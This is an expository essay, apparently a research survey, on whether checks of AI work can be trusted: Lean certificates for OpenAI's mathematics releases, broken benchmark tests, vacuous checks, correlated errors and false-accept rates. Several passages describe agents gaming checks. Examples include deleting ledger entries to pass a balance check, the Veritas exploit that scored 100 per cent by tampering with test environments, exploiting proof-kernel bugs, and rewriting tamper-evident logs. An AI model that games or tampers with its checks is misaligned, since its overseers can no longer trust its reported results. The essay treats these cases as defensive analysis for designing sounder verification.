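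Someone has to find such mismatches by reading the statement. On the Lean project's public leaderboard for AI systems, reviewers examine each new problem before it joins the benchmark, and a program then verifies the solutions. Dividing the work this way saves a great deal of effort, since a reader can skip the proof and study only the final statement and the definitions behind it.

Those definitions can themselves be difficult. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that experiments had long confirmed the theory's predictions with great accuracy, but had not shown that its equations define a mathematically rigorous theory. Proving that they do is part of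 one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

*Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a blog post, complained that the announcement did not explain what "existence" meant. A proof for a small, finite volume of space would be a much weaker result than one for the whole of space. OpenAI had convened five outside physicists, who compared the Lean code with the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. The code runs to about a million lines. A separate written proof of 1,147 pages, which the physicists "do not claim to fully understand", remained unpublished. They could still judge the result because the kernel had checked the steps, so they only had to check what the theorem meant.

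### The release of 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

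OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. No formal proof containing that step would have compiled. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements.

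The fullest later account is Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from the end of November. It reports that some of the corrected papers had contained errors that invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought some proofs would have errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

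So far, the clearest verdicts from outside the proof checker's kernel are negative, partly because reading takes so long. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the 372 families for reusable ideas and corrected some statements and hypotheses, but did not certify the proofs.

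A Lean proof can make people confident of a theorem before they understand why it is true. The release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) was "pretty sure" that it was a proof because it came with a Lean certificate, though he added that humans had apparently so far understood almost none of the proofs in the release.

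The unformalised results need a very reliable reviewer, because the model attempted so many problems. Suppose it can solve 300 of the 4,000 and writes a plausible but false proof for each of the rest. A reviewer who passes every true proof and 5 per cent of the false ones will accept 185 false results along with the 300 true ones, so 38 per cent of the accepted results will be false. These figures are invented, but they show why it would help to know how the model did on the problems OpenAI left out. Sutherland has called for OpenAI to publish its failures.

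*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a system that uses a language model to referee papers. OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems, all of which had passed the company's internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived revision.

### When the certificate and the paper differ

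A theorem can have a valid Lean proof even if its written proof is invalid. A month before the large release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Prize problems. The problem asks whether solutions to the equations of fluid flow always stay well behaved, and OpenAI claimed a proof that they can break down. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17.

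Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that they contain different arguments. They first illustrate the problem with a faulty school-algebra proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative at *x* = 0, whereas the right factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When a user asks ChatGPT to translate this argument into Lean, it uses the right factorisation and produces a valid proof that compiles, even though the user's argument is wrong.

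One lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper concerns an equation *N*φ = *F*, where *N* is a kind of derivative and *F* is a function that repeats in two directions. To control *m* derivatives of the solution φ, the lemma requires control of *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*. The closest Lean theorem requires *m* + 5, so it is weaker.

The difference comes from an infinite sum with one term for each pair *k* of whole numbers. Up to constants, the sizes of the terms work out as follows:

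1. Control of *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* makes its terms shrink like (1 + |*k*|)^−(*m*+4).
2. Undoing *N* can multiply a term by as much as 1 + |*k*|.
3. Taking *m* derivatives of φ can multiply it by another (1 + |*k*|)^*m*.

The terms therefore shrink like (1 + |*k*|)⁻³, fast enough for a sum over pairs to be finite. The Lean code instead uses a sum whose terms shrink like an inverse fourth power, so it needs one more derivative. The paper's argument looks right here, but Lean's kernel has not checked it. Bastounis and colleagues found a larger discrepancy in a bound involving pressure, where both the formula and the reasoning differ.

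They don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch therefore matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. It matters more to mathematicians who want to use the paper's lemmas, because a lemma can be false even though the theorem has a valid Lean proof.

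Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, since resolving an ambiguity can be harder than any computational problem. This worst-case result doesn't prevent anyone from comparing one lemma with one piece of code. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about that lemma, it found the discrepancy in derivatives in about three and a half minutes.

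### Testing a formalisation on examples

One can check a formal statement by trying it on particular cases as well as by reading it. Raza and Milic-Frayling automate this for logic puzzles in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*. In one puzzle, from an American law-school admissions test, six technicians repair radios, televisions and video recorders, and Stacy repairs no type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A language model translates each condition into a formula for a solver, a program that works out what the formulas imply.

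A model might wrongly write that there is *some* type of machine that Stacy and Yolanda don't both repair. The system therefore also asks the model for an example the condition should allow, in which Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions, and one it should forbid, in which both repair televisions. The solver finds that the wrong formula allows the second example too, because Stacy and Yolanda might not both repair radios, so the formula fails. If every condition passes, the system marks its answer as verified.

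With GPT-4 as the model, this raised accuracy on the law-school puzzles to 71.3 per cent, compared with 43.0 for the best earlier system. The system marked about 50 of the 230 answers (21.7 per cent) as verified. Three of those disagreed with the answer key, but the key was wrong. Across five collections of puzzles, the system verified roughly 1,000 answers, all of which matched the corrected answer keys.

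This is an excellent record, but the method is still a consistency check, because the model writes both the formula and the examples and the solver only checks whether they agree. Raza and Milic-Frayling describe it similarly and say that it cannot give a formal guarantee, because ordinary language is ambiguous. It probably works well because writing a general rule and giving an example of it are different tasks, so a slip in one, such as writing "some" for "every", is unlikely to be repeated in the other.

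A misreading can affect both the formula and the example. In the same puzzle, Xena and exactly three other technicians repair radios. A model that misread this as three technicians in all would write a formula for three, give an example with three, and pass the check. The puzzles are also shorter and more precise than many contracts and research papers.

The examples become anchors if they come from someone else. One example would be enough for the bank. An employee who knows that withdrawing 5 from an account holding 3 causes an overdraft would expect the formal claim to fail in that case, but would find that Lean can prove it.

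### Tests that reject correct programs

A passing test shows that a program gave the expected output on the inputs tested. Someone had to choose those inputs and the expected outputs, and either choice can be wrong.

SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 repair tasks from real software projects, in which tests decide whether a model has fixed the fault. People screened the tasks before release to remove unfair ones. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had tests that reject correct solutions. Because of how the tasks were selected, that percentage is not an estimate for the whole collection, but the 82 tasks alone make up 16 per cent of it.

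A test that wrongly rejects a solution can make a pass misleading, even though it doesn't let bad work through. If a test requires a detail that the task never mentions, a model that remembers the project's original fix has an advantage over one that solves the problem from scratch. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

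The computer ran these tests correctly, but people had given it the wrong requirements. The same was true of Salas's rule that blocked complete sets of documents along with incomplete ones. Salas points out that software can apply a definition of finished work without error but cannot establish that the definition covers everything the real task requires.

### Checks that pass when there is nothing to check

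Accounts balance when total debits equal total credits. An empty ledger passes this check because both totals are zero, so an agent that has to balance the accounts can do so by deleting every entry. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check *vacuous* if it succeeds whenever the thing it is supposed to check is absent. The term comes from model checking, a method of verifying hardware and software designs, where researchers have studied the problem since 2001.

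It is easy to accidentally write a check that passes when there is nothing to check. For example, "every entry has a receipt" is true when there are no entries, because it is false only if some entry lacks a receipt.

One checker was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It searched for citations using a pattern built from a list of genuine cases. Court judgments are published in named series called reporters, and the pattern recognised only the reporters on that list. When a document cited an invented case in a reporter that wasn't on the list, the checker did not recognise the citation, so it never looked the case up and passed the document.

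The team tested the checks in its own catalogue of 69 agent tasks and found 47 defective ones, all in software that had already passed review and shipped. This result comes from only one team's software, but it suggests that ordinary review often misses this fault.

A checker could first require that the work exist. That would stop an agent from passing by deleting the whole ledger, but a ledger with one matching debit and credit would still pass. It would be better to compare the number of entries with the bank's own statement, which the agent doesn't control. Similarly, the citation checker could search for anything that resembles a citation and reject anything that isn't on its list.

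Sometimes a check cannot run, perhaps because a file is missing or unreadable. The cause could be bad work by the agent or a fault in the checker. Bhardwaj and colleagues decide by who was responsible for the file, using a list, drawn up before the run, of files the agent may not write. If the agent was responsible for producing the file, they count the problem as a failure of the agent's work.

Formal proofs can also be vacuous. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no such primes exist. A serious theorem is vacuous too if its assumptions contradict one another, which can be hard to see when they rest on many pages of definitions. One safeguard is to prove that at least one object satisfies all the assumptions. Raza and Milic-Frayling's system has a simpler safeguard, which is not to mark an answer as verified if a formula is true regardless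 of the facts.

### One author for the work and the checker

Preventing an agent from editing the tests gives structural independence, but it doesn't help if the agent wrote both the tests and the program with the same misconception. For example, an agent might write a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year, then write a test that expects the answer "leap year" for 1900, which was not one. The program gives that answer and passes.

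Having someone else write the tests helps to the extent that they misread different requirements from the model, or misread the same ones differently. Suppose a model misreads one requirement in ten, and anyone who misreads a requirement misreads it in the same way. If the model's tests share its reading, all its programs pass and 10 per cent of them are wrong. Now suppose someone else writes the tests and independently misreads one requirement in ten. Both read the requirement correctly 81 per cent of the time and both misread it 1 per cent of the time, so only about 1.2 per cent of the programs that pass are wrong. The drawback is that 18 per cent of programs fail their tests, and in half of those cases the test is wrong.

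Bhardwaj and colleagues similarly argue that if the same author writes a checker and invents the faults used to test it, the results show only that the author is consistent. They note that correlated errors matter more as models write both the work and the checker.

Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whoever wrote it. If a model makes the same invalid inference in its paper and in its Lean code, Lean reports an error. A mistake common to both can survive only in the theorem's statement and definitions, because the model writes these from its own understanding of the problem and the kernel checks the proof against them.

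Reviews by language models have no such protection. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an early draft of an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve separate rounds of checking by two Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found no error. OSVerify then found one that affected three places. If each round had independently had a 50% chance of catching the error, the chance of all twelve missing it would have been 1 in 4,096. Either the error was very hard for any of the models to detect, or they shared a weakness that made them all miss it.

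OSVerify ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, so a different way of checking seems to have mattered more here than a newer model. These are case studies of successes, so they can't show how often OSVerify misses an error or reports one that isn't there.

Adding a model reviewer to a mechanical check does not make the result less sound if the system accepts work only when both accept it. Everything the system accepts would also have passed the mechanical check alone. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the false-accept rate therefore cannot rise, even if an agent deceives the reviewer, although the false-reject rate may.

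### What checks the checker

A sceptic can object that every external check rests on something unchecked. A proof checker's kernel depends on the compiler that built it and the processor that runs it. A test depends on its expected outputs, and a gauge on the instrument used to calibrate it. If each of these needs a further check, the process never ends, but if one of them doesn't, it is unclear why the original claim did.

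In a lecture published in 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, gave a practical example of this worry: a compiler that secretly adds a back door to a particular program. The compiler also recognises its own source code and adds the same behaviour to any new copy of itself, so reading the source reveals nothing. A proof checker's kernel could be compromised in this way even if its source code were flawless.

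David A. Wheeler later developed a defence that uses a second, unrelated compiler. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source again. The output should be identical, bit for bit, to what the suspect compiler produces from its own source. Any difference needs an explanation. The tester no longer has to trust the suspect compiler, but must trust that the second one doesn't contain the same trick.

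The regress also arises in logic. In an 1895 dialogue, Lewis Carroll imagined a Tortoise who accepts *A*, and accepts that *A* implies *B*, but will not accept *B* until Achilles writes down a further premise, that if both are true then *B* is true. The Tortoise then demands another premise connecting all three to *B*, and so on forever. The usual lesson is that adding a rule of inference to the premises cannot replace applying it. A proof checker's kernel applies its rules, which is why its checks come to an end.

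The sceptic is right that no check gives certainty, but some checks are still stronger than others. A check's strength depends on how likely its unchecked part is to be wrong in just the way that would hide the subject's error. In the road example, the recorded distance of 10 km might be wrong, but it would hide the faulty ruler only if it were 10 per cent too long as well. An accidental processor fault is similarly unlikely to make the kernel accept one particular false theorem.

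This reply is weaker when the model being checked looks for faults to exploit. A capable model that was rewarded whenever Lean accepted its proofs might find a bug in Lean's kernel, and the error in its proof would then be one that the kernel misses. Running the proof through a separately written checker is a good precaution, because the model would then have to find a fault in both.

A proof checker uses the same kernel to check thousands of proofs, so it is worth examining the kernel far more carefully than anyone could examine each proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) notes that mathematicians have for centuries settled what is true by consensus. With formal proof, they still need to agree on the kernel's rules and on what the theorem means, but the rules and the theorem's statement are usually much shorter than the proof.

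## What a soundness standard should require

"Sound" can mean at least five things, and a check may be sound in one sense but not in another. In the strictest sense, a sound check never accepts a false claim. A bug-free proof kernel meets this standard for claims about what follows from its axioms. A weaker standard allows a check to accept a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the subject does. The sum-check protocol meets this standard even against a prover with unlimited computing power, because the prover cannot predict the verifier's random draws.

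*Computational soundness* covers only subjects with limited computing power. For example, the software that Bhardwaj and colleagues built records every verdict in a file where each row contains a hash of the row before. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a different text with the same code. An agent that edits an early row leaves a mismatch in the next one, unless it has enough computing power to find a false row with the same hash. But any agent that can write to the file could edit the last row, whose hash is not stored in any later row, or rewrite everything and recalculate every hash, and the file would still be consistent. Only a hash of the original last row, kept where the agent cannot reach it, would expose the change.

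A low average error rate is a weaker guarantee, because a subject that finds a faulty argument that passes can submit it every time.

Finally, "sound" can mean that the false-accept rate stays low while the subject searches for something that passes or trains on the verdicts. A bound that holds for every subject guarantees this. A check without such a bound needs an experiment like the one by Kenton and colleagues, who trained a model against a fixed judge.

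### The check comes first

A promise that covers every subject depends on the order of events. The designer fixes the check, the subject chooses what to submit knowing how the check works, and the verifier then makes its random draws. The promise is that this one check accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whichever subject submits it. If the check could be chosen separately for each subject, the promise would be much weaker. It would hold for any false answer, because one can always write a check that rejects exactly that answer.

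Suppose an accountant submits 1,000 receipts, 50 of them invented. An auditor who picks 60 at random after receiving them has a less than 5 per cent chance of missing every invented one. If the auditor announces the 60 in advance, the accountant can make sure those are genuine and will always pass. The auditor can therefore publish the sampling method, but should not reveal which receipts they will check until all the receipts are in.

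Repairing a checker after each exploit has the same problem. The repaired checker catches every trick known so far, but the next subject chooses what to do after the repair, so it can use a new trick that the checker doesn't catch.

### What a pass is worth

Let *p* be the probability that an attempt is correct, *a* the false-accept rate and *b* the false-reject rate. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

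*p*(1 − *b*) / (*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*).

Suppose a subject is right one time in twenty, and a checker accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 500 are right and the checker accepts 450 of them, while 9,500 are wrong and it accepts 475 of them. An accepted answer is therefore correct about 49 per cent of the time.

Retrying does not improve this figure. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the first answer to pass has a 49 per cent chance of being right, however many attempts it took. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the probability of ending with a right answer after *N* attempts is the probability that a passing answer is right multiplied by the probability that at least one answer passes. In this example, 25 attempts produce a right answer 44 per cent of the time, a wrong one 47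 per cent, and none 9 per cent.

Eliminating false rejects would raise the probability that a passed answer is right only from 49 to 51 per cent. Reducing the false-accept rate to 1 per cent would raise it to 83 per cent. With the original checker, the probability would be 95 per cent if the subject were right half the time. To reach 95 per cent with the original subject, the checker could accept only about one in 400 wrong answers. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence would require testing the checker on about 1,200 wrong answers without a single false accept.

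Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often their own checkers passed flawed reasoning. At their upper limit of 1.8 per cent, a pass from this subject would be right 72 per cent of the time, but at the 23.3 per cent they found with new kinds of damage, it would be right 17 per cent of the time.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied language models that write programs until one passes a set of tests. They used a benchmark's original tests as the check and a much larger set to find incorrect programs that had passed. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. For some weaker models, even a program that had passed was less likely to be right than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number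 of retries could make those models as accurate as that single attempt.

In their data, weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. Iyengar, using the same samples, found that stronger models' wrong programs passed more often, with rates ranging from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because the stronger model makes fewer errors, although, as with the terminal agents, its errors are harder to catch. For example, if the weaker model were right 10 per cent of the time and the stronger one 90 per cent, and every correct program passed, then at these rates 88 per cent of the weaker model's passing programs would be right, compared with 97 per cent of the stronger model's. Because the false-accept rate differs between models, a designer who changes models has to measure it again.

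### When more attempts make a pass less reliable

Tasks usually differ in difficulty, and a task on which several attempts have failed is probably a hard one. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. It is right 87 per cent of the time on 58 per cent of tasks and 13 per cent of the time on the rest. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

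In this model, a program that passes on the first attempt is right 84 per cent of the time. The figure falls to 58 per cent for programs that pass on the second attempt, after a rejection, and to 42 per cent for those that pass on the third. With more attempts, it eventually falls to 37 per cent, its value on the hard tasks.

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good on average, so the user should stop after two. If a wrong program does ten times as much harm, the user should not try at all. In the experiments with real programs, when the harm from a false accept was four times the benefit of a right answer, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models shown. This assumes that computing is free.

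### The price of forbidding false accepts

Since false accepts cause most of the harm, a designer might forbid them altogether. Balcan and colleagues calculate the resulting tradeoff for a verifier that learns as it works. The verifier starts with a finite collection *H* of candidate rules for judging arguments, one of which is right. It judges arguments one at a time, and after each verdict an expert reveals the correct one.

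If both kinds of mistake are allowed, the verifier can follow the majority vote of the candidates that have been right so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the verifier makes at most log₂|*H*| mistakes, or ten if there are 1,024 candidates.

A verifier that may never accept a faulty argument has to refuse any argument that a remaining candidate rejects. Each mistaken refusal may eliminate only one candidate, so the verifier can make up to |*H*| − 1 mistakes. For example, suppose exactly one of 1,024 arguments is faulty and each of 1,024 candidates rejects a different one. If the 1,023 good arguments are presented first, the verifier has to refuse them all. If one false accept were allowed, it could accept every argument until it had accepted the faulty one, which would be its only mistake.

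More generally, when *k* false accepts are allowed, the total number of mistakes need not exceed the largest *m* for which

C(*m*, 0) + C(*m*, 1) + … + C(*m*, *k* + 1) ≤ |*H*|,

where C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *m*. For 1,024 candidates, the limit falls from 1,023 to 44 with one permitted false accept, 18 with two and 12 with three.

A verifier can also avoid false accepts entirely while making few mistaken refusals. Suppose a puzzle has ten possible moves and the verifier doesn't know which are legal, which again gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidate rules. If it accepts only moves that the expert has confirmed, it never accepts an illegal one. Each mistaken refusal adds a legal move to its list, so it makes at most ten mistakes. Forbidding false accepts is therefore reasonable when the acceptable steps form a short list, but it leads to many mistaken refusals when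 the verifier must recognise a rare fault among countless good arguments.

These limits hold for any sequence of arguments, including one that a subject chooses after seeing earlier verdicts. They depend on *H* containing the right rule and on the expert's corrections. Balcan and colleagues prove that studying a perfect verifier's records cannot always replace those corrections. If a learner wrongly rejects a good step, the subject may try something that never appears in the records, and the learner may then accept it.

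### Measuring a checker with someone else's errors

For most checkers, nobody can prove a bound on the false-accept rate, so someone has to measure it. The obvious method is to plant errors and count how many the checker misses, but the result means little if the checker's author also chooses the errors. The ledger check, for example, would have caught every error if its author had planted only unequal totals. That result would be as circular as Roxanne's record for her fuel gauge, and it would not show whether the check catches an agent that deletes every entry.

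Copying the expected answers from a working program is no better. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a paper on coding agents that revive old software, reports 28 defects in its own checkers. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the team first blamed the model. Running the original program through the checker had shown only that the two agreed on the cases tested. The paper recommends tests with answers worked out by hand.

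Bhardwaj and colleagues created errors independently of the checker in two ways. Some errors came from programs that altered finished work mechanically, and an automatic test stopped the build if any of those programs could consult a checker. Five AI models wrote the others after seeing only the purpose of each task. The team labelled each altered item as defective based on the intended change, before any checker saw it. Otherwise they might have been tempted to dismiss as harmless any error that no checker noticed, which can push the measured false-accept rate to zero.

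Even so, a clean result meant little once they had used the same errors to guide repairs, as the 23.3 per cent with new kinds of damage showed. Neither source of errors could produce a self-attested check, because both altered the agent's work but not the software that reads it.

The measurement should also include correct work, or a checker that rejects everything will look perfect. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a paper on machine-checked proofs about software repairs, has language-model auditors write both correct and faulty programs to test a specification that is already settled. In *Veritas* (2026), Zhang, Bai and colleagues test benchmark checkers with attempts such as the reference solution, an empty attempt, and the reference with one line missing. They also delete one of the checker's tests and see whether any attempt exposes the gap. If none does, their collection of attempts could not have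 shown whether that test worked.

Expert review does not replace this. Zhang and colleagues write that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks to produce SWE-bench Verified, and the process discarded 68.3 per cent of them. A year later, 26 of the final 500 tasks still had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

### Which requirements to adopt

One candidate requirement is *an anchor outside the subject's control*. *Veritas* describes an exploit that scored 100 per cent on three coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, without solving a single task. The exploit worked because the official checkers ran their tests in an environment that the agent or its work could modify, and trusted the output.

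Requiring an anchor in every case is too strict, because some relations exclude almost every false answer without one. It is also too lenient, because an anchor may not reveal the error in question. For example, knowing the height of one town does not reveal a wrong scale on the road. A better rule would require either an anchor that can expose the likely errors or an argument that the relations already exclude them.

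The standard should also require *a bound on the false sets of answers that pass*, which is a quantitative version of the uniqueness condition. This requirement is the closest to soundness itself, and it applies equally to consistency checks and external checks. It is also the hardest to meet outside mathematics, since nobody can list all the false reports an agent might write about a contract. A designer who invents a convenient list can prove an impressive bound that leaves out the errors that matter. Where a proof is impossible, the designer can at least look for counterexamples like the rescaled distances and the flipped answers, although failing to find one does not show that the check is sound.

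*Measured dependence of errors* matters whenever a system relies on more than one fallible checker. Suppose two checkers each have the error rates in the earlier example, and the system accepts an answer only if both do. If they err independently, an accepted answer is right 94 per cent of the time. If the second checker also accepts half of the wrong answers that the first accepted, the figure is 63 per cent.

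Iyengar measured this with eight language-model judges. For a third of the 11,015 wrong answers on MATH-500, at least six judges accepted the answer. Replacing one judge's verdict with the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent for right answers and from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent for wrong ones. Extra votes make a pass weaker evidence that an answer is right when they increase wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones, as they did here by a small margin. On the science questions of GPQA, extra votes helped, cutting wrong acceptances by a quarter.

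The objection to measuring joint failures is that they are rare among good checkers, so measuring them takes many labelled errors. The measurement is necessary when someone multiplies two checkers' error rates to estimate how often both fail, since that assumes the errors are independent. A designer who claims only that adding a second required check does not increase false accepts can skip it, because that claim is true however the errors are related.

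An outsider can do *held-out measurement* without understanding the checker. But each round of repairs requires a new set of errors, and performance on planted errors may not predict performance against a subject that searches for weaknesses. If a protocol has a proved bound, its mathematics doesn't need this measurement, but its software still does.

A *stated scope* is the easiest requirement to satisfy and to abuse. A statement like "This check may miss errors" is always true and gives a user nothing to act on. *Veritas* takes a more useful approach. Its language model must work from a list of the evidence a checker will receive, and mark a requirement as unchecked if nothing on the list could settle it. If an agent claims to have cancelled a booking, the checker consults the database, and the agent's claim cannot override the database record.

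A soundness standard also has to cover cases where a check cannot run. The program that inspects Bhardwaj and colleagues' records reports failure when it cannot determine whether a record is intact, so missing evidence doesn't count as a pass.

### Treating checks as evidence

Someone could object that these requirements would rule out most of what people know. A woman who remembers leaving her keys in the kitchen has no bound on her false-accept rate, and neither does a reader who learns from a newspaper that a bridge has closed. On this view, a check is evidence like any other, and we should give an imperfect check less weight.

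The mathematics supports this view, because the formula for the value of a pass is a form of Bayes' rule. A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1 − *b*)/*a*, just as a witness's report does. In the earlier example that factor is 18, which raises the odds from 1:19 to 18:19. Answers that pass are therefore right about 49 per cent of the time, which is too unreliable to publish them unread. The checker is still useful, because someone who read only the 925 answers that passed would find 450 of the 500 right ones with less than a tenth of the reading.

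The reliability a standard should require depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, it is worth acting on any answer that is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. In *Trust but Verify*, the answers that Haiku 4.5 accepted on GPQA narrowly meet that threshold, with 84.2 per cent correct, but the best pair's accepted answers on Humanity's Last Exam fall short, with 59.0 per cent correct.

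Strict checking can also do harm when there is no second attempt. Iyengar examined a software agent that repaired 32.5 per cent of faults on its first try. Discarding the repairs that a language-model verifier scored below 0.5 cut the repair rate to 25.1 per cent, because the verifier rejected good repairs and nothing replaced them.

Scores can carry more information than a pass or fail. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scores, repeated evaluation and separate criteria improve a model's judgements. Users can also recalibrate scores when the model being judged changes. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 scoring models let through more of a stronger model's wrong answers than a weaker one's. After Iyengar adjusted the pass marks so that 90 per cent of each model's right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still did.

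All of this is a good case against demanding a proof of soundness for every use. But deciding how much weight to give a check requires some idea of its false-accept rate, and the requirements above are mostly ways to find that rate. The weight can also depend on facts the user never sees. In Stroebl and colleagues' model, for instance, a pass after many failures is much less reliable than a pass on the first attempt, but the two look the same.

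A language model in training changes to pass the checks applied to it, but memories and thermometers do not. People already ask for audits and original documents when a source benefits from passing a check, as a company does when it reports its profits. A rough estimate of reliability is enough for a memory of where the keys are, but it is much less adequate for a model trained on a checker's verdicts.
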